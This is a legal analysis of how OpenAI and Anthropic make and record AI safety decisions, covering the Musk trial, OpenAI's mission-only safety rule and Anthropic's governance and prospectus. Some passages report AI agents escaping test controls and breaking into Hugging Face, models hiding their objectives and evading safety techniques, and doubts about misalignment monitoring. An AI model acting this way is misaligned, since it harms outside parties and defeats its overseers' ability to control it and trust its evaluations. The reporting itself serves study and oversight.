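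On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to FindLaw. Musk sued on 5 August 2024, so the first claim failed if he knew, or should have known, of the alleged breach before 5 August 2021. The cut-off for the second was 5 August 2022.

Musk said that OpenAI had changed gradually, and that he could not have understood how much until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023. That deal let Microsoft receive up to $60 billion. The cap was due to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, doubling in about four years, so Musk had some reason to call the limits on profit illusory.

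OpenAI responded by pointing to what Musk had seen much earlier. Altman had sent him a summary of the proposed for-profit company's terms in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. Musk did not reply to either, but he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the new company. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft". Altman's messages left out important details, including the size of the profit cap and the transfer of nearly all the nonprofit's assets, but the evidence still persuaded the jury that Musk should have acted sooner.

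The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding at once. She said there was so much evidence for it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jurors did not decide whether a charitable trust existed, whether OpenAI had breached one or whether Microsoft had helped. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they also did not reach OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself behaved improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business.

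William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, told reporters that the decision was "a substantive one" and that the facts showed OpenAI to be a mission-driven nonprofit. The first remark is fair if it refers to Musk's delay, but the jury made no finding about the mission. Molo was right that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust". He was confident that he would have won on that question, but that is also untested.

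The January ruling is the closest the case came to deciding what legal effect a stated purpose has. It allows a donor to argue that a charity's broad mission became a binding condition of a gift, although other courts need not follow it. That could make some safety decisions harder to defend. Suppose a donor gives money on condition that a nonprofit's models stay open source, and the directors later keep one secret because it could help someone attack a power grid. If the directors are only interpreting a broad mission, they can argue that secrecy serves the public better, but if openness is a term of a trust, they might first need a court's permission to depart from it.

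Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, reported on 26 May that Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase on his antitrust claims. No appeal ruling was known by early December 2026. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and what Musk knew and when is a question of fact. If he won the appeal, the court would probably send the case back for another trial, where OpenAI's lawyers would have to defend the company's reading of its mission on the merits.

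## OpenAI's charter since 2025: safety decisions judged by the mission alone

The jury in the Musk trial never decided what OpenAI's mission required. By then, OpenAI had already accepted that the directors of its for-profit company would consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. It made this commitment in October 2025, and in return the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose its restructuring. On safety and security issues, OpenAI's charter forbids the balancing that Delaware law requires of directors at other public benefit corporations (PBCs).

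### The bargain with two attorneys general

OpenAI restructured because it needed investors' money. In late 2024 it raised $6.6 billion that would become debt unless OpenAI turned into a more conventional for-profit business, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*. That December, OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run the business without the nonprofit's supervision. The nonprofit would keep a minority stake and fund work in fields such as health care and education.

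In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) called their concerns "serious misconceptions". By then OpenAI had agreed, after pressure from California and Delaware, that the nonprofit would stay in control.

The states had leverage because attorneys general enforce charitable purposes. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Jennings spent a year on her review and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, records Rob Bonta's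 terms. Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection containing much the same commitments the next day.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation also holds Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors.

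### What OpenAI agreed to

On safety and security issues, the mission-only rule in the PBC's charter bars its directors from considering stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest" apart from the mission. The rule also applies to members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board.

A contract between the Foundation and the PBC gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over what the company does on safety and security. The committee can require safety measures or halt a release even if the "applicable risk thresholds" would allow it. OpenAI sets thresholds of this kind in its Preparedness Framework, a policy that grades models by their dangerous capabilities and prescribes safeguards. Managers therefore could not argue that the committee had exceeded its powers simply because a model had passed the policy's tests.

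The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The memorandum also required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, whereas Delaware requires only a statement to stockholders every two years. The PBC's senior managers must be available to meet California's lawyers every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year.

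The mission-only rule bars directors from considering stockholders' returns, but it does not require them to be cautious. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. A board that released a risky model because it expected large gains for medical research would still be considering only the mission. A director who wanted to wait could point to Delaware's summary, which describes the mission as including safe development.

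That director could also cite the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that the memorandum requires the PBC to publish. It is separate from the company's legal charter, the certificate of incorporation. The OpenAI Charter includes long-term safety among its principles and commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition critical of the restructuring, points out that this commitment does not legally bind the PBC because it is not in the certificate. The commitment could still serve as evidence of what the mission means.

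### Whether a charter can forbid balancing

The memorandum describes the mission-only rule as consistent with section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which allows a charter to vary the board's usual power to manage the company. But section 365(a) requires the directors of every PBC to balance three sets of interests, and section 361 gives the PBC rules priority where they differ from ordinary company law. A stockholder could therefore argue that a charter cannot remove a duty the legislature imposed. No court is known to have ruled on the question.

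OpenAI could reasonably answer that section 365(a) concerns how directors manage the business and does not clearly require them to balance every interest in every decision. A company that weighs profit when it sets prices and hires staff, but decides safety questions by the mission alone, has arguably chosen a balance in advance. OpenAI's investors bought shares under a charter that stated this rule. The people affected by OpenAI's products are also part of humanity, so the mission already covers most of the outsiders whom section 365(a) protects.

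Not For Private Gain took a similar view of the law in May 2025. It warned that the mission would not come first in a PBC unless the charter changed the directors' default duties, which assumes that a charter can change them. OpenAI's reading seems more likely to prevail because Delaware courts generally enforce charter terms that stockholders have accepted. The attorneys general also accepted the arrangement, though their agreement does not bind a court.

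If a court struck down the rule, directors could still give safety great weight under the ordinary balancing requirement and delay a model. The ruling would matter more when the board released a model, because a plaintiff could no longer object to the mere fact that the directors had considered profit.

### Which standard of review would apply

The section 365(b) safe harbor protects informed, disinterested directors in decisions "implicating" the balancing requirement. It is also unsettled whether the safe harbor covers decisions in which the charter forbids balancing.

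Directors would argue for a broad reading. Holding back a model affects stockholders, the public and the mission, so the decision implicates the balance in the ordinary sense, whether or not the directors may weigh all three. They would also argue that it would be odd for directors to lose protection because their company had made a stronger commitment to the public. A stockholder would answer that the safe harbor exists because balancing is difficult, and directors who are not allowed to balance do not need it. On that view, the mission-only rule replaces the balancing requirement for safety decisions, so the protection attached to that requirement no longer applies to them.

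Without the safe harbor, a court would probably start from the business judgment rule. Careful directors who delayed a model would be in much the same position as before.

Directors also have no discretion to disobey the charter. A judge interprets a charter much like a contract and does not defer to the directors' reading. The most natural approach would be for the judge to decide first, without deference, whether the directors had considered an interest the charter forbids. If they had not, the judge could then defer to their view of what the mission required. A stockholder who complained only about lost sales would fail, since the directors were not allowed to consider them.

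The meaning of "informed" would also change. In the MPower ruling, Cook reasoned that PBC directors must inform themselves about all three interests. But OpenAI's directors could hardly be faulted for not studying stockholders' losses before a safety decision. They would need to understand the test results, the harm a model might cause, and the good it might do for humanity.

### Whether a director may mention revenue

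Suppose OpenAI has a model that is very good at finding security flaws, and an executive estimates that delaying its release by three months would cost $2 billion. If a director votes for release because the company cannot afford to wait, the charter, read literally, forbids that reasoning because the director considered something other than the mission.

The director could reply that OpenAI cannot pursue its mission without money. Revenue pays for computing power and safety research, and if OpenAI falls behind, a less careful company may lead AI development. The OpenAI Charter lists technical leadership among its principles. On this reading, directors may consider revenue as a means of serving the mission, but not as a return for stockholders.

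The distinction makes sense, but directors could easily abuse it. Nearly every profitable release brings in money that OpenAI could spend on its mission, so if a general appeal to funding were enough, the rule would change only how directors explained their decisions. A court could ask for a closer connection between the revenue and the mission. A director who said the company needed the revenue to pay for a particular security upgrade would have a better case than one who said it needed to grow.

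A similar difficulty arises because the Foundation is a stockholder that has committed $25 billion to health research and to protecting society from AI risks. An SSC member might argue that a delay would lower the value of the Foundation's shares and leave less money for curing diseases. This argument seems barred, because the ban on considering stockholders' financial interests makes no exception for a charitable stockholder. The member could still say that the grants are part of the mission.

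The Foundation will also receive more shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, or about 16.6 percent a year. Not For Private Gain warns that this could give the Foundation a reason to favour speed and bias the SSC's decisions about releases.

The rule also changes which documents help directors in court. An estimate of lost sales in the board papers is evidence at most PBCs that the directors were informed, but at OpenAI it could become a plaintiff's strongest evidence. The board would be wise to keep revenue forecasts out of the papers for safety decisions and to record how each reason relates to the mission.

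That will not fully solve the problem, because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the PBC's board. A director may study a sales forecast for the PBC on Monday and have to disregard it in an SSC meeting on Tuesday. The memorandum requires directors with both roles to take annual training on their duties from the PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers, but it does not require the SSC to write down its reasons. Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general in 2025 to demand records made at the time showing that the committee had considered only the mission.

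### What counts as "safety and security"

Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's summary defines "safety and security issues". The memorandum includes in the term everything SSC members do in that role, and it describes the committee's work as overseeing safety processes for "model development and deployment". A written consent of 15 September 2024 describes the committee's powers more fully, but OpenAI has not published it. The contract that gives the committee its approval right is not public either.

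The rule's scope depends on this undefined phrase. If an issue falls within it, directors may consider only the mission, and the SSC can refuse approval. If an issue falls outside it, the ordinary balancing requirement and its safe harbor apply, and the SSC has no veto.

Whether to release a model that could help someone attack a power grid is clearly a safety issue. The price of a subscription normally is not. Many decisions fall between them, such as:

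- how securely to isolate a model during tests;
- whether to close a team that studies dangerous capabilities;
- whether to sell models to the military;
- whether to lobby against a safety law.

The word "development" suggests that the rule covers the first of these, since testing is part of developing a model. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, reports that OpenAI closed its Preparedness team shortly before a serious security incident in July 2026. Closing a team like that directly affects safety, but managers could call it an ordinary staffing decision. Not For Private Gain regrets that the rule does not expressly cover lobbying, where commercial interests may also conflict with the mission.

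Directors may breach the charter if they treat a safety issue as ordinary business and consider profit, and they may breach section 365(a) if they treat ordinary business as a safety issue and ignore stockholders. Someone has to classify each issue before the board decides it, but the memorandum does not assign that job to anyone. Managers probably do much of the sorting when they decide what to send to the SSC. If they interpret "safety issue" narrowly, they could keep a difficult question from the SSC, the only committee that can veto their answer.

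### Who can enforce the promises

| Promise | Who can enforce it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Mission-only rule | The Foundation and probably other stockholders. Both attorneys general can act through the Foundation. | Outsiders seldom know what the directors considered. |
| SSC's approval right | The Foundation, under its contract with the PBC | Mostly the same people sit on both boards. |
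| Separate SSC chair and second Foundation-only director | Both attorneys general | Two independent directors can still lose a vote. |
| Annual public report | Both attorneys general | The memorandum says little about what it must contain. |
| Regular meetings with the state | The attorney general | The public cannot see what OpenAI discloses. |

The Foundation has the most direct powers. It can replace the PBC's directors, and the company needs its written approval to change the part of the charter that states the mission. It can also sue over a breach of the SSC's contract, though most of its board members help run the company they would be suing.

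California can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where both parties have agreed to appear. The parties are the attorney general and the Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the PBC, so the state might have trouble enforcing the memorandum directly against the PBC. If the PBC refused to publish its annual report, for example, California could ask the court to make the Foundation use its control over the PBC. The memorandum sets no fine for a breach. It lasts until both parties agree in writing to end it, and a future attorney general could agree to that.

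Delaware's attorney general can also sue if the Foundation's directors neglect their duties. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) quotes Jennings as saying that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". Delaware's PBC statute gives attorneys general no enforcement role, however, so Latsonas is too broad in describing them as overseeing public benefit corporations as well as nonprofits. The term is confusing because in California a "public benefit corporation" is a type of nonprofit. The states' power over OpenAI's business therefore comes mainly through the Foundation and the promises the states obtained.

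Other stockholders might sue to enforce the charter, but it is uncertain how large a stake they would need. If the minimum for balancing suits applies, they would need 2 percent of the company, worth about $17 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. That minimum would drop to $2 million worth of shares once the company lists its stock, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner.

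A stockholder could argue that the minimum does not apply, because a suit over the mission-only rule does not seek to enforce balancing. Directors who disagreed would have to explain how a rule against balancing is part of the balancing requirement. They would need much the same argument to claim the safe harbor.

Access to records is another obstacle for stockholders. They can use section 220 to inspect the minutes of the PBC's board, but the SSC belongs to the Foundation, which has no stockholders. Unless the PBC's board received copies, stockholders may be unable to get the notes from the most important safety discussions. An attorney general is better placed to obtain them.

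Most stockholders also have little reason to enforce a rule that excludes their own returns. If they dislike the SSC's caution, they can try to remove the PBC's directors. According to Not For Private Gain, a two-thirds vote of stockholders can remove a director, but stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. With the original stakes, those stockholders held 74 percent of the shares. They would have needed about nine-tenths of those shares to reach two-thirds of the total, so they could not have removed a director without Microsoft's votes. The Foundation would choose any replacements. Stockholders could not remove the SSC's chair this way, because he is not on the PBC's board.

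Although the mission is for the public's benefit, members of the public cannot enforce any of these promises, and neither can OpenAI's users or a company that its models have attacked. They can complain to an attorney general or bring a different kind of claim.

### The first year under the new rules

The best public evidence that the SSC uses its powers is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", that its requests for more information had held up other releases, and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) found the testimony encouraging but noted that the public does not know when or why the delays happened. Some may predate the new charter, since the committee has had written powers since September 2024. Because the company accepted the requests Kolter described, there is still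 no public example of the SSC overruling managers who wanted to go ahead.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the controls on a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff had noticed suspicious activity weeks earlier but had let testing continue.

Not For Private Gain called the incident the most significant test yet of the new arrangement and rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule. The incident is good reason to investigate but does not show that anyone broke the rule, which limits what directors may consider. No public evidence shows that either board or the SSC decided to continue the tests. If engineers made that choice alone, the question never reached the directors, and they may have complied with the rule.

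A stockholder might have a better claim under the duty of oversight, which directors breach if they make no real effort to learn about serious risks. When California sued over the incident in November, it relied on unfair-competition and nuisance law.

The coalition also reviewed 20 commitments in the restructuring agreements. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and "presumed compliant" on eight, often because it knew of no sign of a breach. It rated OpenAI potentially noncompliant on three: the mission-only rule, the resources the PBC must give the Foundation, and the requirement that most of the PBC's directors be independent. The PBC's board decides for itself who counts as independent. Several directors, including the chair, Bret Taylor, run companies that do business with OpenAI. Taylor's company builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Such ties could make it harder to call a director disinterested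 in a release that would help the director's company.

The finding on resources may matter most in practice. The SSC's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. Taylor testified at the Musk trial that the PBC "does AI research and ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". He may only have meant that the company employs the researchers. But a committee that depends on the company for all its technical information will struggle to challenge the company's conclusions.

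OpenAI has emphasised its response to the break-in. It said the SSC would oversee its investigation, and in August it paused some training and testing until it could strengthen security. In September, *Path to Astra* announced that OpenAI's Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in the Preparedness Framework and that it required stronger safeguards. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named four outside groups that would evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models. Those assessments could give the SSC better evidence, provided it sees the results before it has to approve a release.

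OpenAI appointed the second Foundation-only director, Paul Christiano, about seven weeks before the deadline. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who works on keeping AI under human control, joined the Foundation's board and the SSC on 9 September 2026. The memorandum refers to "at least one current" Foundation director, which could mean that someone already on both boards had to leave the PBC's board. But Delaware's summary requires only two directors who do not serve on the PBC's board, and even the critical *OpenAI Report Card* counts the appointment as compliance. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards.

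Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimated a 15 percent risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI within three years and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable. At an ordinary company, a director with those views might be pressed to explain how acting on them would benefit stockholders, but OpenAI's charter makes the risk relevant to the SSC's decisions and excludes stockholders' returns from consideration.

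The first annual report was due around 28 October 2026, counting from the restructuring, though the memorandum gives no date. OpenAI had not published it when Not For Private Gain completed its review in September, and no report was known to exist by early December. The coalition had asked OpenAI to use the report to define "safety and security", describe the SSC's interventions and explain what the committee knew before the Hugging Face break-in.

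## Anthropic: how a company records the reasons for a safety decision

Outsiders know very little about how OpenAI's directors have applied their charter to any particular model. Anthropic publishes more about why it releases or withholds models, and in October 2026 it added a prospectus of roughly 300 pages. But the most useful documents in a lawsuit over a safety decision would be private, because no public document records what Anthropic's directors weighed before a particular release.

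### The purpose in the charter

Anthropic has changed the purpose in its charter since 2021. Willison (2026) points to the company's certificates of incorporation, which Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from Delaware. The first certificate committed Anthropic to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later certificates replaced that phrase with "for the long term benefit of humanity", and the 2026 prospectus uses nearly the same words.

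The older wording would have helped a stockholder who objected to a delay, since holding back a useful model also holds back technological improvement. The newer wording suits cautious directors better because it gives them a reason to accept a loss this year for the sake of people who may benefit, or escape harm, much later.

In a 2023 article about its governance, Anthropic wrote that its PBC status lets the board weigh the effects of its decisions on outsiders alongside stockholders' interests. Its example was "whether to deploy a particular AI system". A court could give that remark some weight, because Anthropic made it years before it had to defend any expensive delay. But the remark shows only that directors may consider the purpose, so a company needs other documents to show that they did.

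| Document | Who can read it | What it can help to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | Anyone | Directors could lawfully weigh the purpose |
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Anyone | The company had a procedure before the decision |
| Risk Report | Anyone, with some material withheld | What managers believed about the risks, and why |
| Public Benefit Report | Anyone | How the company measures its own progress |
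| Prospectus | Anyone | What investors could have known when they bought shares |
| Board minutes and papers | Stockholders with a valid books-and-records demand, and a court | What the directors knew and weighed |
| Trustees' papers | A court, and stockholders if the board received copies | What the trustees asked for and approved |
| Emails and messages | Usually only a court, once a suit has survived a motion to dismiss | Whether the stated reason was the real one |

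Anthropic's public documents show its general intentions more clearly than its reasons for a particular decision. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a promised annual series, divides success into five "pillars". The first is solving the technical problems of AI safety, and the fourth is expanding prosperity and human flourishing. A board could cite the first pillar to justify delaying a model, or the fourth to justify releasing the same model. The report would carry more weight in a dispute over a delay if it set out in advance the test results that would lead Anthropic to wait.

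### Who can hold back a model

Anthropic's managers normally decide on releases. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, describes the procedure set out in the prospectus and the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's policy for managing catastrophic risks. Before each release, an internal group, the Frontier Red Team, studies whether the model could help attackers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final judgment on whether the risk assessment is adequate and how to respond to it.

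As an exception, the policy requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) to explicitly approve the Risk Report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the danger that other developers' systems already pose. A board committee on safety and risk also helps oversee model safety. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

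Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, looked for a rule requiring managers to defer to the board on dangerous releases, but told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he didn't think he had seen one. Delaware law still lets the board make any such decision itself. That would be wise when the cost is high, because an executive who decides alone may fall outside the safe harbor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is also a director, so the record should show whether he acted as an executive or as a director.

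The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has five seats. Its trustees hold no stock in Anthropic and must use their powers to make the company balance profit with its purpose. In late October 2026, the trustees included Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, and one seat was empty. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it called the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI" (Anthropic, 2026).

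The trust exercises that check mainly by choosing directors. It owns the only Class T share, which has no financial value but generally carries the right to elect four of the seven board members. Ortutay reports that the trust nominates the fourth of these directors but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, to appoint or remove that person. If the trustees and the founders disagreed about a release, the trustees could replace three directors on their own but would need a fourth to win a vote.

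An empty board seat can also matter a good deal. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), in early October the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, and the chief executive, Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the six had split evenly over a dangerous model, he would have decided the matter.

The trustees have good access to information. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust for Anthropic, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can sometimes refuse, for example to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. It must also give the trust advance notice of certain major actions, which loops says include the transfer of a sufficiently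 capable model. But Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that the trust "cannot determine the everyday decisions" of directors or managers. Trustees who disagreed with a decision would have to remove directors, and might not be able to remove a majority.

Few stockholders could force the trustees to do their job. Sharma explains that outside investors can enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10 percent of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. Even if only half of Anthropic's stock counted towards the total, 10 percent would have cost about $75 billion at the offer price. By comparison, $2 million of stock is enough to sue the directors over how they balanced competing interests.

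Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly own a single Class F share. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything stockholders decide, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow the split among public stockholders. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

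Public investors therefore cannot vote out a board they consider too cautious, and they cannot remove the purpose from the charter unless the founders vote with them. Anthropic stated in its prospectus that holders of the Class A shares it was selling "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote. An investor who objects to a costly delay can do little except sell the shares or sue.

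The founders also bear much of the financial cost of caution. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. If a delay lowered the share price by 2 percent, each founder would lose about $400 million on paper. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic stock, which reduces their personal stake in the share price but still leaves them a large one. A plaintiff would struggle to persuade a judge that they delayed a product to enrich themselves, unless they had some interest outside the company.

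Observers disagree about how well these arrangements protect the purpose. Frazier called the reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if employees vote with them, and that the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. Experts told Ortutay that the filing gives Anthropic wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. That leeway should help directors in court, but it makes the stated purpose weaker evidence of why they chose one course over another.

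### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to several large companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The programme's purpose was to find and fix security flaws before attackers could exploit them. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to it.

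Anthropic's main reason was the model's ability to find software flaws and write working attacks. The company said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also said it hoped to offer models of similar strength widely once it had better safeguards.

These reasons closely fit the stated purpose. A company that keeps a powerful hacking tool away from criminals and lets people who repair software use it is developing AI responsibly in any ordinary sense of the word. But readers have to connect the reasons to the purpose themselves. Anthropic wrote in the system card, its long report on the model's tests, that the Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. The decision was therefore a matter of judgment, and the policy cannot be used to link it to the charter.

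Anthropic announced the decision in its own name. It has not published a board resolution or trustee vote on the decision, or an estimate of its cost to stockholders. Managers may have made the choice, with or without the board's approval.

Even so, the public record would help Anthropic against a claim that safety was a pretext. The company gave its reason when it announced the restriction, and it published test results that outsiders could examine. By contrast, when OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, they gave only a general reason and no examples. Anthropic also chose a limited release over a full release or none, which suggests that it compared alternatives.

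The record is much weaker on how Anthropic weighed stockholders' interests. Critics might argue that Anthropic restricted the model because it lacked the computing power to serve it widely, or because it wanted publicity. They might also point out that Amazon and Google, which received early access, are large investors in Anthropic. Both hold Class N shares, which have almost no voting rights, so they could not have ordered the decision. But a board paper explaining why Anthropic chose these partners, and what it expected to lose by turning other customers away, would answer such suspicions better than a press release.

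In its Public Benefit Report, Anthropic counts more than 33,000 critical and high-severity flaws that security teams have found with Claude. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that the security firm VulnCheck had counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Neither figure would decide a lawsuit over the April decision, because a court would ask what the decision-makers knew at the time. Most of Anthropic's new public investors could not bring a derivative suit over the decision, since section 327 requires a stockholder to have owned shares when the company made it.

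### What the prospectus can do in a lawsuit

Anthropic described its balancing duty on the first page of the prospectus. Sharma notes that it explained further on that safety assessments may lead it to delay a release, restrict access or withhold a model from general use. This gives investors fairly clear notice that caution could cost them money. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to look more like a normal business.

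The notice is most useful against a claim that Anthropic misled its investors. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought stock in an offering can sue over a materially false or misleading registration statement, usually without proving intent to deceive. Anthropic (2026) reported that its registration statement took effect on 18 November, the day before trading began. If the company delays a model in 2027 and the shares fall, an investor who claims that this possibility was not disclosed will have to show why the notice in the prospectus was inadequate.

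General warnings protect a company only so far. In a 2021 case about Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as only a possibility when it has already happened. If Anthropic had privately decided before the offering to shelve its next major model, a statement about what assessments "may" lead it to do would have been a poor defence. A federal statute that shields many forecasts from lawsuits does not cover initial public offerings, although courts apply a similar doctrine of their own.

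The prospectus is less useful against a claim that directors breached their fiduciary duties, because a warning written in October cannot show that they balanced competing interests the following June. But it can show that the company had long expected such choices, which makes it harder to argue that safety was an excuse invented later. A stockholder could reply that a board with so much notice had ample opportunity to estimate the cost.

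The prospectus also gives little evidence that directors considered the public. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it contains little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes that AI companies issue a second prospectus for the public. Securities law explains most of the imbalance, since a prospectus exists to inform buyers of stock. A board that wanted to prove it had weighed the risks to the public would need other records.

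Some of the warnings could even help a plaintiff. Anthropic told investors in its S-1 filing that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's conclusion that its ability to measure whether its models are aligned (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) "may decline as a result". After an accident, directors who had signed the filing could hardly claim they had not been told that the tests might be unreliable.

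### What "informed" can mean when the evidence is weak

The safe harbor requires an informed decision. The starting point in the MPower case is that directors should gather the material information reasonably available. This is easy to apply to a loan, where the board can ask for another bid, but much harder to apply to an AI model, because nobody can reliably measure some of the most serious risks.

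In October 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

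The two organisations also had different reasons for judging the risk to be low. METR thought it was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. The reason matters to a board as well as the rating, because a conclusion based on good safeguards may hold for the next model too, whereas if the risk is low because of limited ability, the July report becomes less useful with every improvement in the models.

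The public version also omitted some of the evidence. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld, METR judged the company's monitoring to be weaker than the published evidence suggested. A board that relied on the public version would know less about the company than this outside reviewer did, even though directors are entitled to see everything.

Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, or from experts chosen with reasonable care. Before METR's review, Anthropic's directors could rely quite heavily on a Risk Report from their own staff. After the review, they would be wise to ask managers to respond to METR's criticisms and to keep a record of the response. If they never asked, a court would probably still not find them grossly negligent, but a judge might question whether they had relied on the report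 in good faith.

Being informed, in these conditions, should mean knowing how good the evidence is as well as what it seems to show. The directors could ask:

- which tests the conclusion depends on;
- what a model that was hiding its abilities would look like in those tests;
- whether anyone outside the company has seen the full results;
- how soon a better test could be ready, and what it would cost to wait for it.

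No Delaware court has said that directors must ask these questions before releasing or delaying a model. The questions follow from the ordinary rule that directors must consider the material information reasonably available to them, which in this field is often mainly an expert's doubt.

When evidence of a model's risk is weak, the law does not favour either delay or release. A stockholder who objects to a delay could say that the board gave up large profits because of a risk nobody had demonstrated. The directors could answer that the absence of a reliable test was itself a material fact. A board that released the model could similarly argue that it had noted the doubts and judged the benefits greater. The safe harbor would probably protect either board if its directors had understood how little they knew about the risk.

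### A 60-day delay with two sets of minutes

An invented example shows how much difference the record can make. A listed PBC has promised in its charter to develop AI safely for the public's benefit. Ten days before it is due to release a model, its testers report that the model succeeded in four of ten simulated attacks on a power company's network. The previous model failed in all ten. Engineers think they can build a filter to block such attacks in about two months. The board votes to delay the release by 60 days, at an expected cost of $400 million.

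The company secretary might write only this:

> The board received an update on the model. After discussion, the board approved a 60-day delay as consistent with the company's public benefit purpose.

A fuller minute of the same meeting, with the board papers attached, might record the following.

| Subject | What the full minute records |
|---|---|
| Stockholders' interests | The delay will cost about $250 million in lost sales and $150 million for computing power that the company has reserved and cannot use. The company has enough cash for 14 months. |
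| People affected | A successful attack could cut power to three million people. Hospitals that planned to use the model for scheduling will have to wait. |
| Stated purpose | Most directors think that safe development requires a working filter before release. |
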